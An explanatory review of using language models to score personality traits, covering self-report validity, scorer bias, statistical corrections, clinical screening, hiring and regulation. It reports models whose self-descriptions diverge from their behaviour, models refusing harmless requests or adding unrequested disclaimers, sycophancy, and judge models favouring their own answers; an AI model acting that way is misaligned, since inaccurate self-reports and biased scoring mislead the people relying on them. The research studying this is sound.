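Contreras tested models' self-reports against human judgement. He wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, rather than use human inventories. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five factors with an internal consistency of at least 0.93. The models then replied to ordinary requests, and 151 people and a panel of three language models rated the replies on the same five factors.

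The human raters and the panel agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the ratings would have capped the correlations at 0.55 to 0.78, so it can't explain a figure that low. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it much more guarded than average. Only the verbosity factor had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and its interval included zero.

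*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on separate tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias. Big Five scores didn't predict behaviour in any of the tasks. Questions about the specific behaviour did better when asked in the same conversation as the task, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias. But the models could see their earlier answers and may simply have acted consistently with them. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy collapsed.

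*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable self-reports didn't consistently predict their behaviour. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often endorse thinking before acting and then recommend impulsive actions.

By contrast, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports a study of 18 models and calls its test the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. According to St John's College, Cambridge, the researchers compared the test scores with the models' behaviour in real tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies create differences in personality. The Cambridge team also set traits by prompt, and an instruction to be extraverted can change both a model's questionnaire answers and its writing. Contreras compared models without such instructions, which is closer to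 comparing people.

Sakai and colleagues show that a prompt can strongly affect a model's behavior. Their models played a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do badly if both cheat. A model cooperated more when its prompt included its own inventory scores. If the scores had only described how the model already played, adding them should have changed little.

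Researchers can build an AI interviewee with a known trait, which allows a test that isn't possible with people. Gupta and colleagues wrote ten system prompts that each gave a Claude model a particular quirk, hid the prompts from the interviewer and the scorer, and compared each altered model with the plain one. The scores distinguished the altered model from the plain one for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the plain model did just as often. Prompted quirks are probably easier to detect than the differences between two ordinary models, so passing this test is a minimum requirement. The results also depend on the interviewer. For one quirk, an excessive pep that grew during the conversation, the gap in scores was about six points with the best interviewer and one point with GPT-5.

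### Scorers that share the interviewee's habits

Models tend to rate their own answers too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared scorers' ratings with human labels and with ratings from unrelated scorers in seven languages, and found that most scorers favoured models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that without such controls, a scorer's preference can also reflect better answers.

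These studies measured the quality of answers, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar preference when models applied a written rubric, which is closer to scoring a trait. The preference was stronger for answers that the scorer identified as its own. In a trait audit, this bias might lower the sycophancy score of a model from the scorer's own company.

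Using a scorer from another company is an easy precaution, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with human raters. Contreras never let a model rate its own provider's models, yet on the factor for engaging with users and adapting to them, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model panel's ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. Differences in length and formatting didn't explain the gap. A researcher without human raters would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

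This is one result out of five, from 25 models, and Contreras calls it suggestive. A plausible cause is that companies train their assistants in similar ways, so a scorer and an interviewee from different companies may have learned similar standards for a helpful reply. Scorers can also share a habit that is weaker or absent in people. The panel's verbosity ratings correlated with reply word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small models' ratings correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings.

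### Disposition, role or average

Researchers disagree about whether a model can have a trait at all. One view treats a trait as a stable disposition of the model, and the main evidence is that models give similar answers when questioned repeatedly. Mainz University reports that seven chatbots gave fairly stable descriptions of themselves over ten rounds of questions. A disposition should also show in behaviour across conversations, but Kocielnik and colleagues found that this varied by behaviour. Implicit bias reproduced almost perfectly across separate sessions, honesty partly, and sycophancy not at all. So it may be reasonable to describe a model as biased but not as sycophantic.

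Another view is that the model is playing a role. Contreras suggests that training gives models a helpful assistant's way of describing themselves without making their behaviour match it. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, offered nine models pairs from a list of 144 traits and told them to adopt one without saying which. A scorer then worked out the choice from the reply. The models' rankings of the traits correlated at 0.76 on average, with systematic and methodical styles near the top, and they differed mostly on traits such as "poetic" and "playful". This fits a shared assistant role better than nine separate personalities. (All nine ranked "sycophantic" near the bottom, but turning down a trait by name isn't the same as not flattering users.)

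In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison between language models and human personality. They list six characteristics that define human personality and find that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of them.

Nagao and colleagues take a middle position, in which a trait shows itself through the situation. A score is then an average over contexts, and it depends on which contexts the researcher includes. Suppose two models get these sycophancy scores from 1 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

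| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the user's writing | 8 | 6 |
| Disagreement about facts | 2 | 3 |
| Average, half the conversations of each kind | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Average, one fifth about writing | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Model A is the more sycophantic model in the first mix and the less sycophantic in the second. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' scores, because the choice of scenarios is largely arbitrary. In the example, the comparison also depends on which scenarios are chosen. An audit can avoid the problem by publishing a separate score for each kind of conversation, or by weighting the kinds according to how people use the model.

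## For which uses are the scores accurate enough?

The same scorer can be accurate enough to compare two groups of patients and far too rough to choose between two job applicants.

### One person or many

Suppose a scorer correlates at 0.42 with an inventory, the average that Ringwald and colleagues found for daily questionnaires, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The best guess at someone's inventory score is then 0.42 times their model score, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The typical error of this guess is

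$$\sqrt{1-0.42^2}=0.91$$

standard deviations. Guessing the average for everybody, without reading a single transcript, gives a typical error of 1.

If such a scorer rated someone in the Kent State sample one standard deviation above average on extraversion, the best guess for that person's BFI-10 extraversion score would be 3.5, compared with a sample average of 3.03. The 95 per cent range around that guess would run from about 1.5 to 5, the top of the scale.

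Choosing people from the top of a ranking gives somewhat better results, but many of the choices are still wrong:

| Correlation with the inventory | Typical error (standard deviations) | Of 100 people in the scorer's top fifth, how many are in the inventory's top fifth | How many are in its bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 28 | 13 |
| 0.42 | 0.91 | 39 | 6 |
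| 0.72 | 0.69 | 58 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 75 | 0 |

If a model's scores correlate at 0.42 with the inventory's, an employer who uses them to pick the most conscientious fifth of applicants gets 39 of every 100 picks right, compared with 20 by chance. The inventory is imperfect too, since a quarter of its top fifth would change even if people's scores on two occasions correlated at 0.90.

Comparing group averages requires less accuracy. If two groups of 400 people differ by half a standard deviation in their average inventory scores, and the scorer makes the same kind of errors in both groups, its average scores will differ by 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.21 standard deviations. The standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so a researcher would detect it about 84 per cent of the time. The inventory would give the same chance of detection with 71 people per group, but a researcher who already has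 800 transcripts and no inventory scores may accept needing the larger sample.

Averaging cancels only errors that vary randomly from person to person. If the scorer favours one group, as GPT-4 may have favoured women on agreeableness, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

### Scores as data for research

Researchers often use trait scores in a further analysis, such as a regression of income on conscientiousness. Random error in a predictor shrinks its slope towards zero. Error that is related to another variable can create a false association. If older people tell longer stories, and the scorer gives longer transcripts higher neuroticism scores, neuroticism will appear to rise with age even if it does not. Adding more transcripts will make this false result more statistically significant.

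*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of answers in research interviews, used model ratings as predictors and tested whether noise in the ratings had shrunk the slopes. The researchers added more noise, watched how the slopes changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Some predictors were no longer significant after this correction, but an answer's relevance to the research question remained by far the most important. The method deals with random error, so it would not have caught the false age effect.

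Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors by language models change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, with at least five prompts per task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels. Conclusions based on the best models' labels were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, and those based on the smallest models' labels about 50 per cent.

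The 31 per cent is an average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no effect, GPT-4o's labels showed a significant one in 26 per cent of cases. When the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32 per cent of cases and reversed it in 4 per cent. Even on a task where one model reached an F1 score of 0.93, its labels led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Researchers can also abuse the choice of model and prompt. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination produced a significant result. Someone who tries a few prompts and publishes only the one that gave a significant result can therefore support almost any claim. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

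These models are from GPT-4o's generation, and the labels were categories rather than points on a scale, so the 31 per cent doesn't transfer directly to trait scores from current models. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed, and people agree much less about personality.

### Correcting an estimate with a human-scored subsample

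A researcher can correct for a scorer's errors without knowing what causes them, provided that a random subsample of the interviewees also has trusted scores. These could come from an inventory or from trained raters. One such method is prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives its formula for an average, which rearranges to

$$\hat\theta=\bar Z_L+\lambda\,(\bar g_U-\bar g_L)$$

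Here $\bar Z_L$ is the average trusted score in the subsample, $\bar g_L$ is the model's average score for the same people, and $\bar g_U$ is its average for everyone else. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model's scores get.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 interviews and gives an inventory to 100 randomly chosen interviewees. Their average neuroticism is 3.1 on the inventory and 2.7 in the model's scores, and the model's average for the other 900 is 2.6. Averaging the model's scores for all 1,000 people gives 2.61, which is probably about 0.4 too low. The corrected estimate starts from the inventory average of 3.1 and, because the model scores the 100 slightly higher than the rest, falls to 3.0 if $\lambda$ is 1. If the model scored everyone a full point too low, the corrected estimate would be the same, because the error cancels in $\bar g_U-\bar g_L$.

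The gain in precision depends on how strongly the two scores correlate. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and they correlate at 0.42, the standard error from the 100 inventories alone is 0.100. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 raises it to 0.113. The best value, 0.38, lowers it to 0.092, as if the researcher had tested 119 people instead of 100. With a correlation of 0.72, the 900 extra transcripts would add as much precision as 87 more inventories. A weak scorer therefore saves little human work, even when the correction is done properly.

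Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions. Each person gets a predicted score, and people in the subsample also get a correction, which is their trusted score minus the prediction, all divided by their chance of being sampled. Suppose the prediction is 3 for ten people whose trusted scores would all be 4, and one of the ten is sampled at random. That person's new score is 3 + (4 − 3)/0.1, or 13, and the other nine keep their 3s. The new scores average 4, which is the correct average, even though each individual score is wrong. The researcher then runs the regression on the new scores.

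*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and tested it on 18 labelling tasks, where it had little bias and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method is unsuitable when each document needs a correct label, so it can't help an employer or a clinician with one person's score. Its correction also depends on whether the trait is the outcome or a predictor, so *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses two versions for Big Five scores from models that answered questionnaires in the role of particular people.

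The subsample has to be random, with a known chance of selection for each person, so researchers can't pick the clearest interviews. The trusted scores also determine what the corrected estimate measures. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the target as the label that a chosen expert procedure would assign, and say that treating that label as an objective fact needs a further assumption. Likewise, an estimate corrected with the BFI-10 is an estimate of BFI-10 scores, including their flaws.

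Chew and Williams also correct for mistakes by ordinary raters. Two raters label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of it. The expert's labels are used to correct the raters' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. Researchers can send the expert a larger share of the cases where the raters disagree, as long as the cases where they agree also have some chance of selection. In Chew and Williams's tests, the method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using the expert labels alone. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces trusted scores with several imperfect measurements. Using several language models for these measurements would be risky, since they tend to share errors.

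Researchers disagree about how well the corrections work in practice. Baumann and colleagues found that combining human and model labels without correction gave false positives 30 to 38 per cent of the time. Corrections reduced this sharply but missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the fewest wrong conclusions, at about 20 per cent. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on four sets of short texts, where both correction methods came closer to the reference results than a small expert sample did, though design-based supervised learning was inconsistent across datasets.

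Part of the conflict comes from what the papers measured, because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still fall short of significance. The number of texts that experts score also matters more than their share of the data. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts score 5 to 10 per cent of the texts, which is plenty for 50,000 documents. For 500 interviews, that is only 25 to 50 people. Even with 50 people and a correlation of 0.42, the average would have a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations.

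### Tracking change in a person

A patient's neuroticism score can fall between January and June because the patient, the interview or the scorer changed. To rule out the interview, both sessions need the same questions, medium and transcription software, and about the same length. To rule out the scorer, the model version, prompt and settings have to stay fixed. Kishore advises researchers to guard against model updates by recording version identifiers and access dates, keeping the raw outputs, and using models they can store themselves where possible.

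A research team can avoid most of these problems by keeping the transcripts and scoring them all at the end, in random order, with one model. It should also remove dates and mentions of treatment where it can, since a phrase like "now that I've finished therapy" may lead the model to infer an improvement. A clinic needs a score at each visit. When the model changes, the clinic can rescore the old transcripts, or at least a set of anchor transcripts, with the new model before comparing scores.

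Daily changes are hard to interpret even when nothing else has changed. The diary study's correlation of 0.28 for changes within one person leaves a typical error of 0.96 standard deviations, so one patient's rise from Monday to Tuesday means very little. The average change among 200 treated patients is much more informative, especially if the researcher scores a randomly assigned untreated group in the same batch, because seasonal effects, practice at being interviewed and errors common to both groups cancel out in the comparison.

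### Screening patients

Most of the clinical evidence is about symptoms, especially depression, rather than traits. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, reviewed 18 studies. Generative models found 84 to 93 per cent of people with depression or anxiety (their sensitivity) and correctly cleared 80 to 96 per cent of people without it (their specificity). The meaning of these figures depends on how common the condition is. The table takes the lower end of both ranges and applies it to 1,000 people:

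| Setting | People with the condition | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten has the condition | 100 | 84 | 16 | 180 | 32% |
| Half have the condition | 500 | 420 | 80 | 100 | 81% |

In the first setting, two out of three flagged people are healthy. A flag can be a reason for a clinician to interview someone, but it is far from enough to diagnose them.

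A scorer can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the people who are ill. One of the reviewed studies used GPT-3.5, without further training, to detect post-traumatic stress after childbirth from the accounts of 1,295 women. It correctly identified 99 per cent of the healthy women but only 20 per cent of the ill ones. If one woman in ten were ill, this scorer would be right 91 per cent of the time but miss four out of five cases. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined many studies and reported a pooled accuracy of 0.80. Balanced accuracy, which gives the ill and healthy groups equal weight, was 0.71, though fewer studies reported it.

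Scorers can also be less accurate outside the data they were developed on. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* concludes that text-based models detect possible depression about as well as the PHQ-9, the standard nine-item questionnaire. Models that combined text and speech were clearly less accurate on outside data.

Scores for single symptoms are less accurate than total scores. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored interviews with ten actors playing depressed patients. Its totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.97, against 0.99 for the experts. But the experts reached perfect agreement on 11 items and ChatGPT did so on only 2. ChatGPT also tended to rate insomnia too high, and a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient's insomnia would need that score, not just the total. The test was also small, and its scripted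 patients were probably simpler cases than real ones.

A model may be best used as a second reader. In Lenz and colleagues' three simulated interviews, the best models were more accurate than about 64 per cent of the clinicians. The researchers then simulated pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5 per cent of ratings. Letting the model or a senior psychiatrist settle the disagreements gave more accurate ratings than picking one of the two clinicians at random.

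Nearly all of these researchers want people to stay involved. Morales Gil and colleagues call for professional supervision and clear clinical protocols, Ringwald and colleagues call for human oversight for the foreseeable future, and *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* calls for systems that balance automation with oversight. A clinician who sees only the flagged people can rule out the 180 false alarms in the example above, but will not see the 16 people the scorer missed. Interviewing a random sample of the unflagged people too would give an estimate of how many were missed.

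### Choosing employees

For hiring, the evidence on AI interviewers is stronger than the evidence on AI scorers. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and a co-author with a firm recruiting for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with an AI agent or a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to get an offer, start the job and stay for up to four months, and those hired were as productive as the people hired after a human interview.

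Human recruiters made every hiring decision in that experiment from the transcripts and audio, so the result doesn't show whether a model could have scored the transcripts. It does support consistent interviewing, since the AI covered more of the 14 required topics and varied less in its follow-up questions.

*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Pieter Bronkhorst, who also works for an assessment company, and Jurgen Becker. They trained a text classifier on written answers to business scenarios from 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs. Its scores for 1,168 new applicants correlated at 0.63 with those of three experienced assessors. The classifier was built to score competencies such as strategic thinking, so the result provides little evidence about zero-shot trait scores. A further test added a real-world outcome for 80 leaders at one manufacturer.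 With 80 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.49.

Agreement with assessors also doesn't show that scores predict outcomes. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the teachers' pupils learned. Models that agreed better with the observers did not agree better with the learning gains, and in many cases higher ratings went with smaller gains. Combining several models made this worse. Learning gains are a noisy measure of one lesson, but employers face the same problem, because how someone comes across in an interview can differ from how they work.

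None of the zero-shot trait studies discussed here followed applicants into a job, so how well such scores predict performance can only be estimated roughly. Suppose an inventory of conscientiousness correlates 0.25 with job performance, and a scorer correlates 0.42 with the inventory but measures nothing else that predicts performance. The scorer then correlates 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.11, with performance. Of 100 people hired from the top fifth of its scores, about 56 would perform above the applicants' average, compared with 64 for the inventory and 50 for random hiring. A company hiring thousands might find that improvement useful, but a low score is a poor reason to reject any particular applicant.

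### Professional standards and law

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* in 2014 as professional guidance, not law. The *Standards* require evidence that a score is reliable and that it is valid for each intended use. A study of volunteers' diaries therefore does not meet the validity requirement for a hiring test. Test makers who score complex answers by algorithm should also document the basis for the algorithm and what answers at each score level look like.

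New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace hiring or promotion decisions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that scores above the median and divides it by the share in the highest-scoring group.

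With a gap as large as the one in GPT-4's agreeableness scores for Facebook users, about 67 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men would score above the median, so the ratio of the men's rate to the women's would be 0.49. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require evidence that the score predicts anything, so a tool that assigned scores at random would do very well in the audit.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, state how accurate the systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight and tell candidates when such a system is used. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December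 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the amended text before relying on either date.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data such as faces or voices. A scorer that reads only a transcript appears to fall outside this ban, but one that also analyses the applicant's tone of voice may be covered.

### The minimum a study should report

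Kishore and Baumann and colleagues both give reporting lists for studies that use model ratings. Adapted to trait scores from interviews, a minimum would be:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision or analysis the scores are for |
| Scorer | Model version and access date, full prompt, settings, and every combination tried |
| Interview | Questions, length, medium, transcription method, and what the interviewees stood to gain |
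| People | Who they were and how widely their scores spread |
| Repeatability | Agreement across runs, wordings, models and, if possible, a second interview |
| Accuracy | Correlation and typical error against the inventory or raters, with intervals, for each trait |
| Distinctness | Correlations between different traits, for the scorer and for the inventory |
| Gaps | How often the transcript had no evidence for a trait, and what the scorer did then |
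| Bias | Differences between groups, and the effect of transcript length |
| Human subsample | Its size, how the researchers drew it, and any correction based on it |

Separate figures for each trait are essential because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, which scored texts about daily stress, the model's scores correlated with those of a standard word-counting program at 0.79 for mentions of other people and 0.08 for anxiety. The word-counting program may be at fault for the low figure, but readers can only consider that if the figure is reported.

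A study meant to support decisions about individuals should also report how many people the scores would wrongly select and how many they would wrongly reject at the intended cut-off.
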